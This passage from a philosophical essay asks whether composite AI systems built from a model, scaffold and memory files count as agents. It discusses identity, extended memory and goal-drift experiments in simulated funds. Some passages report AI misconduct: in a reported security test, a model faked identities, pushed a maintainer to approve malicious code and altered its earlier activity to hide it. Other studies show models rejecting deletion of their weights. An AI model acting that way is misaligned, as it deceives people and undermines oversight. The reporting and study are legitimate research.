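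A harder test is to remove the instruction as well as the person. The library system would then have only the tendencies that fine-tuning gave its model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* suggests that general leanings outlast particular instructions, since the models it tested ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found that such rankings predicted models' behaviour less well when the models weren't choosing between outcomes. A leaning that appears in a model's answers but doesn't affect its conduct need not be a goal, however long it persists.

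Every system that uses the same model also has these leanings. Isabella was the only character in Smallville who intended to hold a Valentine's Day party, but a user had typed that intention in and could as easily have typed another. A composite system's most distinctive goals are therefore often easier to replace than the ones it shares with other systems.

Subgoals that nobody specified provide another kind of evidence. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. In a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked into the maintainers of some software, created several false identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One incident can't show how often this happens, but Fourie treats the deception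 as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed in but which help a system achieve the goals it was given.

Popa would reply that these subgoals only served a goal that people had set. That is a good reply to the claim that the system had acquired a new ultimate purpose. But a salesman who bribes an official to meet his employer's target has an aim that the employer never gave him, and we would need to mention that aim to explain what he did. The same is true of a system that creates false identities.

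The model may instead have been repeating a pattern from its training texts, many of which describe people who deceive others to get what they want. Barandiaran and Almendros say that such texts give a model's output the structure of purposeful behaviour without the purpose. One could compare the two explanations by repeating the test with the maintainer's approval no longer necessary. The false identities should mostly disappear if the system was deceiving people to get that approval, but they might well remain if it was repeating a familiar story.

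How strongly a goal resists replacement is a poor guide to whether it is the system's own. When Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods in a model, it often abandoned those in the prompt when challenged, but usually kept those trained into its weights. Goals may behave similarly. But a goal doesn't have to survive a challenge to be an agent's own. An engineer who stops work on a bridge when her firm cancels it was still trying to build the bridge, and carrying on in secret would make her a worse employee without making her more of an agent. Similarly, the programmer can replace the library system's instruction in a few seconds, but until she does, that instruction determines whether the system changes line 14.

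## Which system is the agent, and does it stay the same one over time?

The library's programmer deals with a single repair system, but several overlapping things are at work when line 14 changes. One is the model, which may be serving thousands of other customers at the same moment. Another is this particular run, meaning the text in the context window and the model's processing of it. There may also be a character, if someone has told the model to answer as "Max, the library's careful engineer". Finally, there is the whole composite system, and one could add the programmer to make a larger system still. If a technician copies the run, replaces the model or deletes the notes, whether the agent survives depends on which of these things it was.

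### What are people talking to?

The philosopher David Chalmers has asked this question about conversations with language models. The abstract of his Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes what we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really believes anything.

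*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains why Chalmers rejects the two obvious candidates, the model and the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. As for the hardware, successive replies may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. A "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation using whatever hardware is free, avoids both problems. But a chat service may switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

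A thread is just as real when it is spread over many machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* borrows Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though computers around the world maintain it. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* mentions another of his parallels, the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. One brain supports two streams of memory, much as one model supports many conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience, but List and Pettit's conditions leave it out too.

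Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting conversation partner exists. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a model's processing to the next, and that this is too little to make a single mind. They reply that he overlooks the intermediate results that the model saves at every layer for each word fragment and uses in later steps. When Llama 3 predicts the 101st fragment of a text, it uses 64,000 links to these saved results (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

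Some of these links carry something like an intention. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A state representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began writing and guided it towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

A different model can't use these stored results and has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might aim for another rhyme, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore disagree with Chalmers and think such a conversation contains two minds in succession. Moving the same model to another server matters less, because the model arrives at almost exactly the same states when it processes the transcript again.

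This answers Birch for a single conversation, but it doesn't explain how the library system finished its repair. The scaffold emptied the context after the fourth turn, which broke every internal link even though the model stayed the same. Only the note about leap years carried the work forward. Explaining the whole repair therefore requires a system that includes the notes and the tools. Chalmers's question doesn't involve tools because a conversation partner only has to talk.

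### Is the agent a character?

Beckmann and Butlin think that characters deserve more attention. Fine-tuning gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, but long conversations can draw it into others. In a study they describe, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In one model, four directions in the activations accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The most important direction in all three models ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to fantastical ones, such as demon.

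Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the results it had stored during its own earlier turns, shifting them by about 15 per cent along this direction. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. The experiment is preliminary and used only one model, but it suggests that a character lasts partly because the model draws on its own past states.

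One could therefore say that a mind lasts as long as one character is active in a conversation. Or one could identify it with the mechanisms in a model that produce the character, so that the same mind appears in every conversation where that character does. Beckmann and Butlin take both views seriously but acknowledge a difficulty for the first. When Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived an iron rod passing through his brain, people said he was "no longer Gage" because his personality had changed. Yet he was the same man, with his old memories. A new character in a conversation likewise has access to everything the old one left behind.

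A firm can also become ruthless under a new director and remain the same firm. So for a system like the library's, a character is better understood as a way the agent behaves than as the agent itself. Smallville is different because each character has its own memories and plans, so "Isabella" is the name of a composite system.

### Copying, replacing and deleting

Suppose the repair system has maintained the library's programs for a year. The technician could copy the whole system, including its context and notes, and start the copy at a second library. She could also replace the model and keep all the text, or keep the model and delete all the text.

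| If the agent is | Copying produces | Replacing the model produces | Deleting the text produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same agent in two places | A new agent | The same agent |
| One run of one model | Two agents with a shared past | A new agent | A new agent |
| A thread | Two agents with a shared past | The same agent | A new agent |
| A character, as this model produces it | The same agent in two places | A new agent | The same agent, if the character returns |
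| The composite system | Two agents with a shared past | The same agent, if it still follows its records | A doubtful case |
| The composite system and its user | Two agents, perhaps with one user in common | The same agent | Probably the same agent, since the user remembers the work |

If copying the repair system produces two agents, it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original. They can't both be, because the technician could switch one off while the other carried on. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle using imaginary people who divide in two, but real organisations divide too. When a firm splits, the contracts may name one half as its successor, or neither, but both halves can still hold beliefs, pursue goals and act. Similarly, both copies of the repair system can meet List and Pettit's three conditions even if nobody can say which one is the original.

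Suppose the technician makes one of the other two changes after the fourth turn of the leap-year repair. If she replaces the model, the new one can read the note and write the right rule. If she deletes the note, the old model may well repeat its mistake. What this system has learned about the library's program and the next step it has planned depend on the records, while its skills and general leanings depend on the model.

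### How a group outlasts its members

List and Pettit distinguish a group, which can stay the same while people join and leave, from a mere collection of people, which becomes a different collection whenever its membership changes. Their view that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions is compatible with a group surviving such changes, since other members could have produced the same attitudes.

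The century-old housing charity has none of its original staff, but its charter still states its purpose. Each newcomer takes on the duties of an office, such as treasurer or secretary, and the charity's records show what it owns and owes. If the treasurer resigns halfway through buying a field, her successor can read the file and complete the purchase.

A composite system has counterparts to all of these. Its notes and logs are its records. The step in the scaffold's loop that calls a model is like an office, which a newer model can fill. Standing instructions can serve as a charter. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, starts every prompt with files called SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, which describe who the agent is. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network whose members are all AI agents, found that agents with these files had distinct voices and kept their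 preferred topics from one session to the next.

A charter has this effect only if the people in the organisation treat it as a charter, and the same seems to be true of an identity file. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that agents reliably took on a persona when system-level instructions anchored it. Without that anchoring, the conversation history could sustain the persona or undermine it, even though information about it was still in the context. An agent could also resume a conversation without resuming its identity. But such identities are hard to measure. When three models used the study's original scheme to classify the same 17 replies from anchored agents, the number they classified as identifying with the persona ranged from 6 to 17.

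Asking the system what it is doesn't settle the matter either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave five models different conceptions of themselves. When the models were led to think they were a whole agent, they rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses. Four of the five rejected it less often than when they were led to think they were the weights. Their answers partly reflect what the researchers had led them to think they were.

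The comparison with a charity is weakest when the technician replaces the model. Charities usually replace staff one at a time, so newcomers can learn unwritten habits from colleagues. A new model takes over all at once and inherits only what is in the files, as if the charity had replaced its entire staff overnight with strangers who had only its archive to learn from. We would probably say that the charity had survived if the strangers honoured the old contracts and continued the old plans, but we might say that another organisation had taken its name if they interpreted the charter so differently that they sold all the houses. Similarly, a composite system with a new model could be more or less the same agent, depending on how much of its earlier work it continues.

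### Is a memory file part of the agent?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue against the kind of boundary that would leave the notes outside the agent, as something it merely reads. In their example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too.

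Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue against saying that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, because every explanation of what he does would then need an extra step, like explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the difference between their beliefs lies in the notebooks.

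Clark and Chalmers name four features that make the notebook part of Otto's memory:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

The library system does better than Otto on consultation, because the scaffold copies the notes into the context on every call. Smallville's characters do worse, because the software doesn't always retrieve a memory when it matters, as with Tom's invitation to Isabella's party. Easy access also depends on how well the software searches. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to attribute a belief to someone who struggled to recall it and often failed, and a huge file with a poor search function would be similar.

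Automatic acceptance is more doubtful. A model may give up a claim in its prompt when challenged, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and a developer can instruct it to check its notes before relying on them. But Otto might also change his mind if a passer-by told him the museum had moved. The condition seems to require only that he act on an entry unless he has reason to doubt it, and the library system does that.

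The leap-year note comes about as close to meeting the past-acceptance condition as an unconscious system's note could, because the model wrote it after receiving the test results. An identity file written by a user would fail the condition. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this condition, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Otto was an agent before he had a notebook, so the argument can't show by itself that a model and a file make an agent. It does show that if the composite system is an agent, its notes can be part of it even though they are outside the model. The program under repair is also a file the system consults, but it belongs to the environment because the notes describe it and the system is trying to change it.

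The user might also be part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind may include another's, given enough trust, reliance and access, as when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. The library's programmer gave one instruction and left, so she doesn't qualify. A programmer who answered the system's questions all day and approved every change to its memory would come closer. She and the software would then resemble a small firm with one member who is already an agent. The software could still be an agent within it, as a department can be within a company.

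### Are such systems too unstable to be agents?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that memory and tools solve the problem of identity. The underlying model is still stateless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Its output is partly random and can change greatly with small changes in wording. The model receives everything as text, so a memory file, they argue, only adds more text to the next input. They set four conditions that any agent must meet, and think systems built on language models have difficulty meeting all of them.

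| Condition | What it requires | How a system may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | An observer can distinguish the agent from its surroundings and from other agents | Two systems share a model and some of their notes, so it's unclear whether there are two agents or one |
| Continuity | The agent remains the same during a run | The model contradicts a decision in its own notes |
| Persistence | The agent remains the same from one run to another, despite small disturbances | The same instructions and software lead to a very different plan the next day |
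| Consistency | Descriptions of the agent and its actions don't contradict one another | The system answers a reworded question differently |

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turn these conditions into scores from 0 to 1. For identifiability, they start several copies of an agent from the same prompt and calculate what share of them describe themselves in the expected way. For continuity, they test whether the agent can use earlier information, such as an ID number it received three steps before. The consistency score is the share of pairs of answers to reworded questions that agree. For persistence, they ask the agent to describe itself and its goals in each of D sessions, and compare each description F with the next:

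P = 1/(D − 1) · Σ max( 0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (d_max + ε) )

Here d measures how different two descriptions are, d_max is the largest difference between any two of them, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula is flawed because it measures each change relative to the agent's own largest change. Suppose the description shifts by 0.01 from one session to the next over three sessions, and the first and last differ by 0.02. The score is about 0.5, and it would still be about 0.5 if every difference were ten times as large. With only two sessions, almost any difference gives a score near 0.

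Five small experiments applied the scores to agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Identifiability was 0 in all five because the agents didn't reliably state their assigned name and role. The other results were mixed. In the persistence experiment, agents scored perfectly with and without a searchable memory, but they planned better without it. In one experiment, agents planned well even though they scored 0 on recovery, the fifth measure, which tests whether they return to their original identity after a disturbance. An agent evidently doesn't need to state its name correctly to pursue a goal, so these scores are little evidence of whether it meets List and Pettit's conditions.

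Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, offer a more relevant measure, which tests whether the parts of an agent's identity are ever active at the same time. Suppose a system must analyse a hospital's data without revealing patients' names. Its context might contain the task at one step and the privacy rule at another, but never both at once. It would answer correctly if asked about each separately, yet it could still publish the names, because the rule wasn't in its context when it chose what to publish.

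They divide a system's activity into periods of several steps. The weak persistence score is the share of periods in which every part of the identity is active at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. If the weak condition holds in nine periods out of ten and the strong one in four, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. The strong score can never exceed the weak one. A large gap means the system has the right records but often doesn't use them together. This is also relevant to whether those records count as memory by Clark and Chalmers's standard.

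Organisations have the same problem. A charity's trustees may vote to spend its reserves without consulting the written rule against doing so. Organisations also keep much of what they know in files, share staff and advisers, and sometimes reverse a decision because different people came to the meeting. Few companies would be agents if these failings ruled out agency.

Perrier and Bennett reply that a corporation persists because of reliable legal practices, which don't depend on anything like a language model. But legal identity is different from agency. The law can preserve a company that no longer does anything, and an unregistered chess club can pursue its aims for decades. It also isn't clear that an agent has to last long. A man who forgot each day's events overnight would still be an agent each day, and a firm that left him a file every morning could carry out plans that took him months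 of work.

Their objection is stronger as a point about who reads the files. If a charity's secretary misreads the minutes, a trustee who was at the meeting may correct her. In the library system, only the model reads the notes, and it also writes them. A failing test will probably reveal a mistake about line 14. In a job without tests, such as answering a library's letters for a year, one misreading could enter the notes and influence every letter after it.

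## Is the test too easy, and how coherent are today's systems?

A wall thermostat registers the room's temperature with a metal strip that bends as the room cools, has a dial for setting the target temperature, and switches on the heating when the room falls below that target. If List and Pettit's robot is an agent because it sets fallen bottles upright, the thermostat seems to be one as well. An opponent could then accept that a composite system is an agent but argue that this tells us almost nothing, since the same is true of a thermostat.

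The bare model makes the problem worse. It can explain how thermostats work, but it fails the condition on action, which the thermostat passes.

A stricter definition could exclude the thermostat. Jørgensen and colleagues' condition for non-trivial agency would, because a thermostat follows the same rule in every context, but it would exclude the table robot for the same reason. List could reply that an electrician can explain everything a thermostat does by describing the strip and the switch, without mentioning goals. For a realist, however, that is only evidence that the thermostat isn't an agent, and the thermostat could still meet the three conditions.

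Opinions differ on slightly more complicated machines. List includes robotic floor cleaners among the weaker systems that might be only tools. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little agency in a light switch with a motion sensor, which can only start one of a fixed set of responses. But a robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room by wandering around it, start itself from time to time to check for dust, and stop when the floor is clean, and they see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind. It uses information to get something done, unlike a speck of dust that a draught might carry along the same path.

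### Standards that a thermostat can hardly break

List and Pettit also expect agents to meet standards of rationality, at least under favourable conditions. An agent's attitudes should fit the facts and one another, and lead to appropriate action. Organisations and AI systems can fall short of any of these standards.

NASA's attitudes failed to fit the facts in 1986, when its risk assessment missed the danger that exceptionally cold weather posed to one component of the space shuttle Challenger. The component failed and the shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off. List notes that one might see this mainly as a failure of the organisation rather than of particular people. A company makes the same sort of mistake when it keeps planning for demand that its own sales figures contradict. The library's repair system would make it if a tool's output showed a failed test but the system recorded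 that all twelve tests had passed. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept a false baking temperature is a less clear case, because they trained it on thousands of forged documents. We would hesitate to call a company irrational if it went wrong because its auditors had received forged accounts.

A firm's attitudes conflict when its sales department promises customers a machine in March but the production plan that the same board approved schedules it for May. Tom's memories of Isabella's party in Smallville conflicted in a similar way.

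The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. Its operator presumably wanted passengers to arrive safely, but List reports that an inquiry found the company's safety procedures to be terrible, so its actions didn't fit its goal. Some AI systems fail similarly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) describes models that ran a simulated investment fund, correctly identified the fund's goal and then kept shares that worked against it.

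A thermostat can fail the first standard, for example if someone puts a lamp underneath it. But it meets the standard of consistency trivially, because it has only one reading and one setting and so can't contradict itself. A composite system may have an instruction, a plan and hundreds of notes, all of which could conflict. Calling it an agent implies that these mostly agree and together guide what it does, which could easily turn out to be false. So the claim can be informative about a composite system even if the definition also admits thermostats.

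### Agency by degrees

One can also avoid the objection by asking how much and what kind of agency a system has. Dung distinguishes five dimensions of agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

Goal-directedness, the most basic level, means that a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. Following Dennett, Dung counts a system as having a goal if attributing that goal helps us predict or understand the system. A pocket calculator isn't goal-directed because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. At a higher level, a system works out which action has the best expected outcome. A system that acts from habit has learned which actions tend to bring rewards but doesn't represent the outcomes. Psychologists can distinguish the two in animals by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

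A system has minimal autonomy if it can start behaving without someone deliberately activating it, and more if its behaviour depends on what it has learned instead of what its designers built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency on this dimension, though they score highly on all the others. Planning requires having learned to respond to how useful different means are for reaching an end, and a system has more of this capacity the further ahead it can plan. The last dimension, which Dung calls intentionality, is acting for reasons. He suggests that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

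Dung says that language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy, and that we can best predict them by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. The other entries in this table apply his definitions to the systems discussed here.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bare model | Composite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, since it restores one temperature after a disturbance | Minimal, since it behaves as though aiming for accurate text | At least minimal, since it tries another edit when one fails |
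| Autonomy | Minimal, since it switches itself on but learns nothing | None, since it waits for someone to send it text | Some, since it can run on a schedule and learn through its notes, but people set most of its tasks |
| Efficacy | High, though only over one temperature | None, since someone or something else must act on its text | Low to high, depending on its tools and on how closely people supervise it |
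| Planning | None | Low, since it can plan a rhyme but keeps no plan after the reply | Higher, since its notes preserve the next step |
| Acting for reasons | None | Doubtful, since it may lack settled beliefs | Uncertain, since it revises its notes but may not reflect on its reasons |

According to Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The composite system therefore has more agency than the bare model. The thermostat and the bare model can't be ranked, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but the model scores higher on planning. This makes it less surprising that the thermostat passes a test of action that the model fails, since the test measures something the thermostat is better at.

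If a programmer must approve each edit, the composite system may score lower on efficacy than the thermostat, which nobody supervises. By the same rule, we then couldn't say that the system has more agency overall than the thermostat. Dung's efficacy dimension doesn't count how many different things a system can affect, which is one reason to consider a different set of dimensions.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and proposes four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality is the range of domains in which a system can act. A thermostat would score about as low as possible on goal complexity and generality, while a system that can edit programs, write to suppliers and search the web would score much higher. The four dimensions don't include acting for reasons, and the paper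 doesn't require an agent's mental states to resemble a human's. It argues that a robot may cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

The two lists serve different purposes. Dung wants to compare humans, animals and machines, partly to ask which of them might matter morally. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* is about how to oversee AI systems. Its scale of autonomy is adapted from one that engineers use for self-driving vehicles, and starts with systems that can act only as someone dictates. An inspector might reasonably worry more about an autonomous system that acts in many domains than about one that can reflect on its reasons but only controls a boiler.

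Chai and Railton's list is longer, with seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They also explain more fully than the others how the capacities depend on one another. A system uses its picture of the world and its goals to form expectations about what each action would achieve, chooses an action on that basis, and learns when the result differs from what it expected. The library system went through this sequence when it changed February to 29 days and a test for another year failed. A thermostat can't learn this way because it forms no expectations to compare with results.

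None of these schemes entirely removes the need for a threshold. Dung says that a system without even minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving on its own and knock things over, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. His threshold is low enough to include bacteria. The threshold's position matters less, though, if one also says how far above it a system is and in which respects.

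### Running an investment fund under pressure

How goal-directed a composite system is depends partly on whether it keeps to its goal when other things in its context suggest another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital. A language model managed the fund, using tools for tasks such as trading shares. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's context, gave it a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers arranged the shares so that the two goals required opposite choices.

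Each step of the simulation represented three months. The model received new share prices, news reports of successful competitors, complaints from the fund's staff and investors, and technical questions meant to distract it. Once it started to give in to the pressure, it also saw articles praising its new strategy. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

To measure goal drift, Arike and colleagues compared a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

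drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the model invested in line with its goal. If the model invested 80 per cent that way in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Any negative result counted as zero. The score for each condition is the average over 20 pairs of runs.

They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. When the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal", drift fell significantly in every case.

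In another version, the model first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making enough money to support a later move into low-emission shares. The longer this phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. Organisations can go wrong in a similar way, as when a charity that starts raising funds to build houses ends up devoting itself to fundraising. In the hardest setting, the best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 word fragments, but every system drifted at least a little. The drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the context.

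Menon and colleagues used the same simulated fund to test newer models. Their measure depends on what the fund holds at each step, so a model that has drifted can recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the amount invested in line with the goal, M is the amount invested against it, and T is the total budget. If three quarters of the budget is in suitable shares and the rest is in unsuitable ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A score of 0 means perfect adherence to the goal, and 1 means the model has put the whole budget into unsuitable shares.

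With a firmly worded prompt and pressure for 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. The researchers then made the task harder by having models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Each new model received the full record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and had ten steps to correct them while the pressure continued. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini had also been required to pursue low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps before switching to profit.

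Finally, they had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Unlike the "standard" versions of the models, the "thinking" versions write out their reasoning before acting.

| Task | Reliable models | Less reliable models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the goal for 30 steps under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Take over a fund that has drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The other newer models, to varying degrees |
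| Take over a fund that has drifted after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 | The other newer models, to varying degrees |
| Adopt a new goal after a change to the system prompt | GPT and Gemini models, and thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Each test was run only ten times, and many models did well in some runs and badly in others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones. The improvement over GPT-4o-mini suggests that some of the failures may not last.

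### Is a system that drifts incoherent?

Goal drift means departing from the system prompt, and a system can do that while its attitudes remain coherent. A human fund manager might receive twenty letters from investors who care about the climate and decide that the fund should change direction. She would be disobeying her original instructions, but her beliefs, new goal and purchases could still fit together.

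A second simulation makes the difference clearer. Menon and colleagues had models decide the order in which an emergency department should see patients, with instructions to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration pressed for treating the most seriously ill first, and at each step a critical patient had a 20 per cent chance of dying. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number there could have been. Suppose two insured and two uninsured patients are waiting, and the model puts one uninsured patient at the front and the other at the back. Two of the four possible pairs are wrong, so drift is 0.5. The score would be higher still if the model put both uninsured patients first because they were dying. Few people would take that as evidence that the model had no coherent goals. (The simulation had only five runs per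 experiment. It gave preliminary signs that the findings carry over from the fund, but the effect of taking over a bad record depended heavily on the setting.)

The test with a rewritten prompt also separates disobedience from incoherence. The models nearly always pursued only profit or only low emissions. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after its instructions had changed, so it had the wrong goal but acted consistently on it. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether such models failed to notice the change, which would be a failure to register the facts, or chose to keep the old goal because of what had gone before, which would not be a failure of rationality.

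Better evidence of incoherence comes from the funds that models took over after a long period under a temporary goal. Most of the models recognised that they should now pursue profit, and they put each new quarterly budget into profitable shares. But they didn't sell the low-emission shares they already had, although the prompt explicitly told them to use the whole budget. The same models had recovered fully in other settings, so inability alone doesn't explain why their actions didn't fit the goal they had identified.

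Unclear instructions can make a system look incoherent. GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to its goal when the prompt didn't explicitly require it to use the whole budget, including existing shares, but it kept to the goal consistently when the prompt included that requirement. An employee might also leave old investments alone if her manager had mentioned only new money. Other models improved little or not at all with the clearer prompt, so ambiguity explains only part of the problem.

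The researchers tested whether models drift because they are unclear about which instructions take priority. They put a profit goal in the system prompt and followed it with a user's message asking for low emissions, without any other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it often drifted in the other tests, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. How well a model ranked its instructions was a poor guide to how well it resisted drift.

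### What longer tasks measure

A system that loses its goal every few minutes is unlikely to complete work that takes hours, so success on long tasks is indirect evidence of coherence. The best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

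These figures measure success on tasks and don't directly measure whether a system's attitudes are coherent. A model could complete two five-hour programming tasks while making contradictory claims about the same facts. It could also pursue its goal consistently and fail because it didn't know enough about programming, as a consistent person might. The half of tasks that a model fails could include failures caused by incoherence and failures caused by lack of knowledge, and the time horizon doesn't distinguish between them.

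Tasks such as managing a fund or a business for many simulated months come closer to measuring persistence, because the work has no natural end and early decisions affect later ones. Menon and colleagues mention one such study, by Backlund and Petersson in 2025, which found that models differed widely in how well they followed a complex goal over a long period. A poor result on these tasks might still come from bad business sense rather than a lack of persistence.

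### How much inconsistency can an agent have?

People can resolve to save money and then book an expensive holiday a week later, and companies are no more consistent. List and Pettit's standards allow for such lapses by applying at least under favourable conditions, but this qualification is useful only if we decide which conditions are favourable without looking at where the system fails. A bakery can't excuse late deliveries by calling busy mornings abnormal if most of its mornings are busy. Letters from dissatisfied investors are a normal part of a fund manager's job, so unfavourable conditions don't excuse a model that gives way to them. Taking over another model's records is also normal for a composite system, since developers replace the model and rely on the notes to carry the work forward. The difficulty that models had with GPT-4o-mini's record therefore counts against them. Exposure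 to forty thousand forged documents about baking would be a better excuse, because it isn't a normal part of the work.

An agent can also be inconsistent in ways we can only describe by mentioning its goals. A pension fund might adopt a policy against tobacco, apply it to every new investment and neglect to sell its old cigarette shares. Its behaviour is inconsistent, but we would still need to mention the policy to explain what it buys. The same goes for the models that bought profitable shares and kept the old low-emission ones.

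A more serious threat to agency is that something simpler than goals might explain the behaviour better. Arike and colleagues found signs that models under pressure increasingly repeat patterns in their context. If a model merely continues whatever pattern it finds in the record, we can predict its next purchase from its previous ones without assuming that it wants to maximise profits. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run, because once a model has bought profitable shares for ten quarters, both predict that it will buy them in the eleventh.

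The harder tests in *Inherited Goal Drift* do distinguish them, because in those tests the record conflicts with the instruction. Qwen3-235B generally followed the record. It continued GPT-4o-mini's drift when it took over the fund, and continued its own earlier strategy when the researchers changed its goal. GPT-5.1 had the same fund and the same tools, but followed the instruction in both cases. So whether a composite system really has a goal can depend on which model is inside it.

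Following the record may still be a weak form of agency. Changing the goal resembles the psychologists' test of making a reward less attractive, and by that test Qwen3-235B behaved as if out of habit. Dung would still count habits as evidence of preferences, though he would give the system a low score for goal-directedness. Qwen3-235B also did not always copy, since at the start of an ordinary run it had no record to continue and chose shares that suited its instructions.

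The standards can therefore allow for contradictory notes, occasional lapses and a good deal of resistance to change, and they must if companies are to meet them. But under a system's ordinary working conditions, new information or a new goal should still usually change what it does in a way that makes sense. A fund that bought the same shares regardless of its instructions or the market would not meet the standards, even if its record looked steady.

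## Can many AI agents together form one further agent?

A collection of complete AI systems resembles a company more closely than the library's repair system does, because each member may already have beliefs and goals. Computer scientists often study how such agents interact, but List notes that they pay less attention to whether the collection itself becomes an agent. List and Pettit argue that a group of people can have attitudes of its own, and their argument starts from a problem with voting.

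### Three judges and three reviewers

A court of three judges has to decide whether a singer must pay damages to a theatre. By law, she must pay if her contract banned her from singing elsewhere and she did sing elsewhere. Otherwise she owes nothing.

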